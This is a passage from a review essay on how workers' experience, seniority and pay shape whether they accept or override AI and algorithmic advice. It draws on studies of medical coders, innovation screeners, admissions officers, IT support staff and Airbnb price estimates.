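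The measure of experience is weak too. Every recruiter had at least a year in the field, and the recruiters classed as more experienced were the 72% who agreed, in a questionnaire after the task, that they had considerable recruiting experience. How the task went could have influenced their answers. Guessing a maths score from a short application is also a narrow skill that years of hiring for other qualities may not teach.

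### Practice at the task and seniority

Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, ran a field study at a publicly traded company whose staff code medical charts, which means reading a patient's records and entering the diagnoses as standard codes. The researchers built an AI system to help the coders and analysed the work chart by chart. They distinguished narrow experience, measured by how much of this specific task a worker had done, from broad experience, measured by seniority.

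Workers with more practice at the task gained more from the AI, but senior workers gained less than their junior colleagues. The researchers attribute the senior workers' smaller gains to lower trust in the AI, not to seniority itself, and think the distrust probably comes from seniors' broader responsibilities. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, they add that senior workers were more sensitive to the AI's imperfections.

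Two coders may each have handled 20,000 charts, and only one may also answer for a team's mistakes. Both can quickly see whether a suggested code fits the record, but the team leader has more to lose from a wrong code and may still reread the whole chart. A study that measures experience only by years in the job would group them together, and could find no effect of experience because the effects of practice and responsibility cancelled out.

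The result supports the claim about catching errors only indirectly, because the researchers measured productivity. A practised coder may speed up because she can check a suggestion in a few seconds, but a coder who accepts suggestions unread also speeds up. The seniors may have gained less because they spent time catching mistakes that others let through. People who have coded the most charts may also have been quick from the start, and quick workers may learn new software faster.

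### Screening ideas without a right answer

Many expert judgements can't be checked against a correct answer, which makes it harder to say what counts as catching an error. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They asked 228 people to decide which of 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity should go on to the next round. Of these people, 72 were experts from among MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and young people from a leadership programme.

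Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 (long since surpassed by newer systems), or with a recommendation and a written rationale. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries (42%), while people without AI passed 68% of the entries they saw. Some recommendations to fail an entry were based on fairly factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, and others on a judgement of the entry's overall quality.

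Lane and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced experts and non-experts about equally. Their overall test supports this, but it measures how often people passed an entry. If non-experts follow the AI more, they pass more entries when it recommends a pass and fewer when it recommends a failure, and these effects offset each other. The breakdown by type of recommendation avoids this problem by measuring how many percentage points each group moved towards the AI's recommendation, compared with people with the same level of expertise working without AI.

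| The AI's recommendation | Experts, no rationale | Non-experts, no rationale | Experts, with rationale | Non-experts, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7.4 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 16.4 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 19.1 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 12.3 | 23.4 | 26.6 | 34.4 |

Non-experts moved further towards the AI than experts did in all six comparisons, by an average of 7 points without a rationale and 10 with one. Only the gap for recommendations to pass that came with a rationale is statistically significant by itself. The gap on matters of judgement disappeared when the researchers allowed for each person's general leniency. The evidence weakly suggests that experts are harder to sway.

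Following the advice less helps experts only if the advice was bad. Outside judges later rated the entries, and by those ratings people who saw recommendations without rationales selected good entries better than people without AI. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people who saw rationales also did better than people without AI. They followed the recommendations more often than people who saw only recommendations, but chose no better. If the advice was useful on average, experts who resisted it may have made worse choices as a result. Neither version reports the quality of experts' choices separately.

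The two groups also differ in ways other than their knowledge of health ventures. Experts and members of the leadership programme received $15 to $20, while the 113 undergraduates got course credit. The experts spent about 13 seconds longer on each entry. Staff who screen entries for a living may care more about the outcome than students in a data analysis course.

Lane and colleagues suspect that a different kind of skill matters, which they call AI interaction expertise. When the AI judged that an entry failed a factual criterion and gave its reasons, people who clicked around the entry more were more likely to override the AI. They may have been checking carefully, or they may have already disagreed and gone looking for grounds to pass the entry.

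### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Two equally accurate algorithms can give the same person different scores, and a useful reviewer should keep the choice of algorithm from deciding the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether admissions officers at a selective American university do this. The officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 that reflected how likely the university was to admit the applicant, based on its past decisions. For 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers computed scores from two similarly accurate models and showed the officers one of the two at random.

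Both models combined many small decision trees and used the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. They gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

Among these applicants, the officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which model's score they saw.

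That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But so few applicants are admitted that one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, from 4% to 5%. The best estimate is that an applicant's chances rise by about a tenth. An applicant would care about an accident of that size, even if grades and essays matter much more.

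The result is evidence against the idea that officers defer to whatever score they see, but weaker evidence that they correct it. Lee and colleagues point out that the results would look the same whether officers weighed the score and discounted small differences or paid it little attention. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Neither score was wrong in the way a planted BI-RADS category is. All of the reviewers were trained professionals, so the experiment also can't show that novices would have been easier to sway.

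Research on child welfare comes closer to supporting the claim. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who screen hotline calls using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Like the very experienced radiologists, they picked out bad scores, and they did so in their ordinary work.

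Professional judgement can also make an algorithm's results worse. Albright (2019) studied a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a default decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode the default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

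## When experience helps, when it hurts, and whether pay changes the answer

Practice may teach people to spot bad recommendations but also make them less willing to accept good ones. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (*Organization Science*, 2022), Allen and Choudhury argue that both happen to the same workers at different speeds, and that people with moderate experience gain the most from an algorithm.

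### Why the benefit might rise and then fall

People learn fastest in their first years at a job. Someone who repairs faulty servers learns much more from the eleventh repair than from the thousand-and-first. Allen and Choudhury therefore expect the ability to judge an algorithm's advice to rise quickly with experience and then level off. They expect workers to keep growing more reluctant to accept the advice, partly because of the studies of baseball fans and national security professionals. The invented figures below show how many more cases out of 100 a worker might get right with an algorithm than without one.

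| Years of experience | Gained by judging advice well | Lost by refusing good advice | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| 13 | 22 | 20 | 2 |

Between the first and fourth years, skill adds ten cases and reluctance takes away three, for a net gain of seven. Between the seventh and tenth years, skill adds only two and reluctance takes away five, for a net loss of three.

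The pattern depends on the assumed numbers. If reluctance led people to lose only one more case every three years, the net gain would rise from 2 to 16 and never fall. If people learned almost nothing from practice, the gain would shrink from the start. Allen and Choudhury use this second possibility to explain the results for the national security professionals, since people who forecast world events have little chance to learn about cause and effect.

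Earlier research somewhat supports each half of the argument. Allen and Choudhury describe an experiment by Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) in which people new to patents used an algorithm to search for earlier inventions. Only those who also had access to patent examiners' knowledge could interpret the algorithm's results correctly. They also cite Li (2017), who found that expert reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health were better informed and more biased about projects in their own areas.

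The mammogram experiment fits the theory less well. The radiologists' ability to catch wrong suggestions improved mainly in the most experienced group, where it should already have levelled off under the theory. Radiologists at every level of experience accepted right suggestions about equally often. The most experienced group had only five members, so the mismatch may be chance. But because the theory allows the gain to rise, fall or do both, it can fit most results unless researchers measure skill and reluctance separately.

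### Help tickets at an Indian technology company

Allen and Choudhury tested their explanation at an Indian technology company with more than 100,000 employees. Its IT support staff handle help tickets, which are requests from colleagues to reset a password, grant access to a server or fix a security problem. Most of these problems have a runbook, a set of step-by-step instructions. The company has over 7,000 runbooks, and finding the right one can take half an hour.

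A team at the company had built a tool that compared the words and short phrases in a ticket with those in more than a million past tickets, then listed the runbooks that seemed to match. The worker picked one, checked settings such as the server address, and had the tool run it. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. Current language models can do far more than this kind of word matching.

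The company ran the experiment, with advice from Allen and Choudhury. Managers strongly encouraged staff to volunteer, and 154 did, though one was ill on the day. The volunteers were aged 23 to 35 and had up to 15 years' experience. After an hour's training, each had four hours to solve eight tickets, four by hand and four with the tool. The two sets were usually the same tickets with details such as the user's name changed. Each worker was randomly assigned to start with the tool or by hand.

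Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Workers resolved 70.3% of tickets with it and 68.0% without it. But its effect differed greatly by experience, as the table shows in percentage points. The last column uses only the first appearance of each ticket, so that nobody had already seen the problem.

| Experience | Workers | Gain from the tool, all tickets | Gain from the tool, first appearances |
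|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 45 | −21.2 | −29.4 |
| Over 3 and up to 6 years | 44 | +16.2 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Over 6 and up to 9 years | 26 | +19.8 | +21.1 |
| Over 9 years | 38 | −5.1 (not significant) | +4.8 (not significant) |

Allen and Choudhury also fitted a curve to the gain, allowing for differences between individual workers. Leaving aside the terms that don't depend on experience, the curve is

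gain = 0.085 × years − 0.006 × years²

The gain peaks at about seven years of experience (0.085 / (2 × 0.006)) and returns to a newcomer's level by about 14 years.

A curve of this type has to bend back somewhere, so it can suggest a fall where the real gain only levels off. Allen and Choudhury checked for this by fitting separate straight lines for less and more experienced workers. The first sloped up and the second sloped down. A random forest, which assumes no particular shape, also produced a rise and then a fall.

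### Why novices and veterans turned down right suggestions

The logs recorded each step for tickets handled with the tool. Out of every 100 such tickets, the top suggestion was right on about 90. Workers accepted it on 76 of those and rejected it on 14. They also found the right runbook on about four of the ten tickets where the top suggestion was wrong. They therefore chose the right runbook for 80 tickets, ten fewer than if they had always accepted the top suggestion. They resolved only 70, mostly because some workers chose the right runbook but left a wrong setting in it.

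When workers turned down a correct suggestion, about four times in five they chose no runbook and "released" the ticket, leaving it for someone to solve by hand later. The least and the most experienced workers both did this often, but Allen and Choudhury think their reasons differed.

Novices seem to have released tickets they found hard. Colleagues of the same grade took about nine minutes longer on the tickets novices released than on the tickets novices attempted. The most experienced workers' tickets showed no such difference, so difficulty doesn't explain their choices. Allen and Choudhury take this as a sign that these workers were averse to the tool's advice. They may also have released the tickets that looked most dangerous, which this comparison could miss because the time a ticket takes is a poor guide to the damage a mistake could do.

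In interviews, novices said they released tickets because they didn't know what to do with them. They thought it was easier to solve a problem properly by hand than to repair a mistake made with the tool. They also had no clear idea how often the tool was right, or how that compared with their own accuracy.

The inexperienced radiologists did the opposite and accepted most suggestions, right or wrong, after seeing ten correct ones in a row. The IT novices had no such evidence, and they had a third option besides accepting the suggestion or solving the case themselves. So people who can't judge advice may accept nearly all of it or refuse a lot of it, depending on what they believe about the algorithm and the consequences they face for a mistake.

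Veterans could usually recognise a runbook and knew what it was for, but they distrusted a tool that showed only a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", and not the steps it would carry out. Because the company's systems depended on one another, they worried that a repair in one place would break something elsewhere. They also expected to be held responsible for the result. One worker with 12 years' experience said, "We cannot go blindly before seeing anything." Allen and Choudhury point to a similar finding among experienced radiologists, who bear legal and financial responsibility for their diagnoses and ignored an algorithm when they couldn't examine its reasoning.

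Fear of replacement is a less likely reason. Resolving tickets took up about a quarter of the workers' time, and they described it as menial work that they were glad to hand over. But the interviews are weak evidence about motives, because the interviewers told veterans that experienced workers had often released tickets with correct suggestions, and people can easily come up with reasons for a result they already know.

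The scoring also penalised caution. The experiment treated a released ticket as unresolved, but in ordinary work a veteran who releases a ticket can still solve it by hand. The score also didn't include the server crashes that veterans were trying to avoid. If a crash costs the company much more than half an hour of a veteran's time, some of what Allen and Choudhury call aversion may be good judgement.

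### How firm the rise and the fall are

The evidence that the gain rises with experience is stronger than the evidence that it later falls. When only first appearances count, workers with six to nine years' experience gained 50 points more than those with up to three years, about five times the standard error of the difference. Workers with over nine years gained 16 points less than the six-to-nine group, only about one and a half standard errors. When all tickets count, the fall is clearer, at 25 points and more than three standard errors, because each worker then serves as their own comparison.

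Allen and Choudhury say that their analysis of first appearances confirms their main result, but it does so only partly. Workers with three to six years' experience gained 16 points when all tickets counted but nothing when only first appearances did. With so few people, the two figures could differ by chance. Still, the only group that gained in both analyses had 26 members.

Nobody can assign years of experience at random, and this company sorted its staff into three grades mostly by length of service. It wrote a separate set of 40 tickets for each grade. The top grade had seven to 15 years' experience, greater permissions and usually harder tickets. To separate experience from rank, Allen and Choudhury repeated the analysis within the middle grade and found the same rise and fall. But that grade had only about 43 people with three to ten years' experience, so it included few veterans.

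Responsibility may therefore explain the fall better than years of experience do. Medical coders with more seniority also gained less from the AI, while those with more practice at the task gained more. If veterans refuse advice because they will be blamed for mistakes, an employer could change their behaviour without changing what they know, for example by letting them preview or undo a repair. Allen and Choudhury recommend giving veterans more transparency and control, and suggest helping novices by explaining how accurate the tool is and reducing the consequences of mistakes.

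They did not test these remedies. Telling people how accurate an algorithm is may not be enough, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew that their best algorithm was right more than 99% of the time and still departed from its recommendation for about one applicant in seven.

The experiment lasted only four hours, and workers showed no sign of learning to trust the tool in that time. A veteran who watched the tool repair servers safely for a month might release fewer tickets.

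Allen and Choudhury also expect the curve to flatten as algorithms become more accurate, provided that people know how accurate the algorithms are. If a tool is right on 90 tickets out of 100, a skilled worker can correct at most ten errors. If it is right on 99, the worker can correct only one and has 99 chances to reject a right answer. Skill at judging the suggestions would then matter less, and reluctance to accept them would matter more.

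### Whether a bonus would have changed the veterans' minds

The company's experiment did not vary pay, but the interviews suggest why a bonus for accuracy might have done little for veterans. Suppose a veteran can solve a ticket by hand in 20 minutes, and she values that time at £4. She thinks running the suggested runbook without reading it first has a one in 100 chance of crashing a server, and avoiding the blame for a crash is worth £500 to her. Accepting the suggestion therefore has an average cost of £5 in blame and saves only £4 of time, so she releases the ticket. A bonus of £1 for each resolved ticket does not change this, because she also earns it by solving the ticket by hand.

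Researchers use bonuses partly to give participants the motives of the people they stand in for, as Kaur and colleagues note. But a student paid for correct answers doesn't risk crashing a server, so if veterans worry mainly about blame, a bonus can't make students a good model of them.

### Pay and familiarity in the Airbnb experiment

The best evidence on whether experience changes the effect of pay comes from Greiner and colleagues, whose performance pay raised the weight that people gave to an algorithm's price estimates by about 0.09. They divided the 989 people who received advice in four ways and estimated the effect in each half. These are the effects of performance pay, compared with fixed pay, on the weight of plain AI advice:

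| How they divided participants | Lower group | Higher group | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with Airbnb | 0.142 (241 people) | 0.080 (748) | 1.2 |
| Knowledge of Vienna | 0.097 (666) | 0.082 (323) | 0.3 |
| Familiarity with the task | 0.061 (562) | 0.126 (427) | 1.5 |
| Overconfidence | 0.148 (348) | 0.081 (641) | 1.5 |

Pay increased reliance in all eight groups, and each increase is statistically significant. Pay has a larger effect on inexperienced people in the first row and on people who know the task in the third. The difference between the two groups in either row changes the final answer by about 2.50 for someone who first guesses 60 and then sees advice of 100.

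Greiner and colleagues' published table gives a separate estimate for each group but no test of the gaps between groups. The last column above approximates that test by treating the two halves of the sample as independent. None of its four values reaches two, so chance could explain all four gaps. The experiment would have needed about three and a half times as many people to reliably detect a gap as large as the one for task familiarity.

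The gaps also fail to hold among participants who read that the advice drew partly on human experts. In that group, the published estimates add up to a performance-pay effect of 0.030 for people with little Airbnb experience and 0.050 for the rest, and of 0.063 for people unfamiliar with the task and 0.014 for those familiar with it. Both gaps reverse, as does the gap for knowledge of Vienna. Only the overconfidence gap keeps its direction, and it shrinks to 0.015.

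One larger gap appeared under tournament pay, which raised the weight on plain AI advice by 0.126 among people familiar with the task and by 0.022 among the others, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. But this is one of eight such comparisons, four for each kind of pay, and a gap this large would appear by chance in at least one of them roughly one time in nine.

The gap seems to come from one group of people familiar with the task. There were about 70 familiar people in each of the six combinations of pay and description. Those on fixed pay with plain AI advice gave the advice the least weight. The weight was 0.10 to 0.13 higher in each of the other five combinations, which involved a bonus, a prize, the human-expert description or two of these together. Familiar people may have had a mild reluctance to use the advice that any one of these was enough to remove. Or the 70 people in the lowest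 group may just have been unusually resistant to advice, which would make every other combination look effective.

Pay could matter more for either inexperienced or experienced people. People who have rarely used Airbnb may have no firm view of their own, so money may be enough to make them rely on the advice. People who know the task may be attached to their own estimates and need money to give them up. The categories also cover different kinds of experience. A frequent guest in Lisbon may know nothing about prices in Vienna, and someone who has never booked a flat may be comfortable guessing prices. None of the categories identifies people who set prices for a living, and the participants were about 25 on average, so even the "experienced" half had far less practice than a veteran.

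The bonus in the 1986 honours experiment may have made people who overrated themselves abandon a good rule. If that happened here, performance pay should have lowered the weight that overconfident participants gave to advice. The overconfidence row shows that it raised that weight by 0.081, more than three times the standard error. The increase was smaller than among other participants, which fits that explanation, but the difference could be chance. Overconfidence might matter more where the algorithm's advantage is small, as it was in the honours task.

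### Whether pay helps the skilled or the unskilled more

Older experiments without algorithms have produced conflicting results on the same question. Awasthi and Pratt (1990) gave people judgement problems and paid some of them about $2.42 (in 1997 dollars) for each correct answer. According to Camerer and Hogarth, paid participants spent 5.7 minutes on the task and unpaid ones 4.2, but the paid group's error rate was only slightly lower, at 41% versus 46%. Pay cut errors from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on "perceptual differentiation", a psychological test that Camerer and Hogarth describe as one measure of intelligence, but did not reduce errors among the rest.

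These figures suggest that some people may have done worse. If the high scorers were half of the participants, the other half's errors must have risen by about 13 points for the overall fall to be only five. If the others' errors did not change, the high scorers were only about a fifth of the group. Either way, Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) point out that pay made people at every skill level work longer, but only the highly skilled performed better as a result.

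Bonner and Sprinkle also describe a much longer experiment, in which people multiplied numbers in their heads for 90 hours over 12 weeks. Everyone knew how to multiply, but some were far better at it. Pay made everyone work longer, but it made only the skilled people work harder. Pay also improved two measures of performance among the skilled and one among the unskilled. So skill can affect both how people respond to a bonus and what their extra effort achieves.

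Jamal and Sunder (1991) found nearly the opposite in experimental markets where people traded a commodity. Pay made prices less erratic when the traders were new to the market, but it had little effect on experienced traders. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one session of practice improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the pay. For bidding in auctions, they report a far higher estimate by Smith and Walker (1993), which they give as ten times the pay in one passage and twenty times in another.

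The tasks probably explain the difference. Someone new to a market can learn to trade sensibly by concentrating, and performance pay encourages that. A trader with an hour's practice already does most things right, so a bonus can improve little. On a hard judgement problem, concentrating doesn't help people who lack the ability to find the answer. If so, performance pay should help newcomers more when checking an algorithm's advice takes only care, as with a mistyped number, and help experts more when it takes knowledge, as with the rules on emissions.

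In the effort model from the research on bonuses for solving cases, raising the stakes also raises how accurate advice must be before people accept it. The table doubles the money at stake for the novice and the expert from the earlier example.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right alone | 60% | 85% |
| Cost of the effort | 2p | 0.5p |
| Accuracy at which they accept advice, 6p at stake | 26.7% | 76.7% |
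| Accuracy at which they accept advice, 12p at stake | 43.3% | 80.8% |

Doubling the stakes raises the novice's threshold by four times as much as the expert's, because working out a case takes the novice four times as much effort. But a bonus changes what people do only if the algorithm's accuracy lies between the old threshold and the new one. If the algorithm is right 78% of the time, the bonus makes the expert work the case out, which raises their accuracy from 78% to 85%, while the novice accepts the advice either way. If it is right 35% of the time, the bonus changes only the novice's behavior, though few employers would use such an algorithm. If it is right 90% of the time, the bonus changes neither person's behavior. An experiment could therefore show that pay affects only experts, only novices or nobody, depending on the algorithm's accuracy.

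The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the tool are. The novices at the Indian company did not know this, and they rejected suggestions that they would have accepted under the model. Paying them more for accuracy might have made them even more cautious. It might also have led them to find out how often the tool was right, if they had had a way to.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

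No published experiment appears to have randomly varied pay among both professionals and novices using the same AI advice. Greiner and colleagues varied pay but did not compare professionals with novices, while Logg and colleagues, Dell'Acqua, and Allen and Choudhury studied working professionals but did not vary their pay.

Comparing workplaces that pay for accuracy with workplaces that don't would not fill the gap, because people partly choose how they are paid. Bonner and Sprinkle review several experiments that let participants choose their payment scheme. In Chow (1983), people who chose to be paid for reaching a target were more skilled and performed better than people who chose a flat rate. Waller and Chow (1985) found the same pattern, but contract type made no difference to performance after they controlled for skill. If a clinic that pays for accurate diagnoses attracts the best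 doctors, they may override an algorithm more often and more wisely than doctors elsewhere, even if the pay itself doesn't affect how often or how well they do so.

People choose a pay scheme based on how skilled they think they are, which may not match their actual skill. Paying for accuracy could therefore also attract overconfident people, who are more likely to reject good advice. Even if an experiment showed that the bonus made a firm's existing staff override the algorithm less, overrides across the firm might rise each year as new people joined.

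Pay may also change how much people learn. Bonner and Sprinkle cite multi-period experiments in which paid participants' advantage over unpaid ones grew with time on tasks that need skill, and they suggest that pay leads people to develop better strategies. Someone with a financial reason to study an algorithm's mistakes could become good at spotting them after a few months. Experiments with ten Airbnb listings or four hours of help tickets can measure how pay and experience affect people's use of advice on one day, but a bonus kept for years could also change how fast novices become experts.
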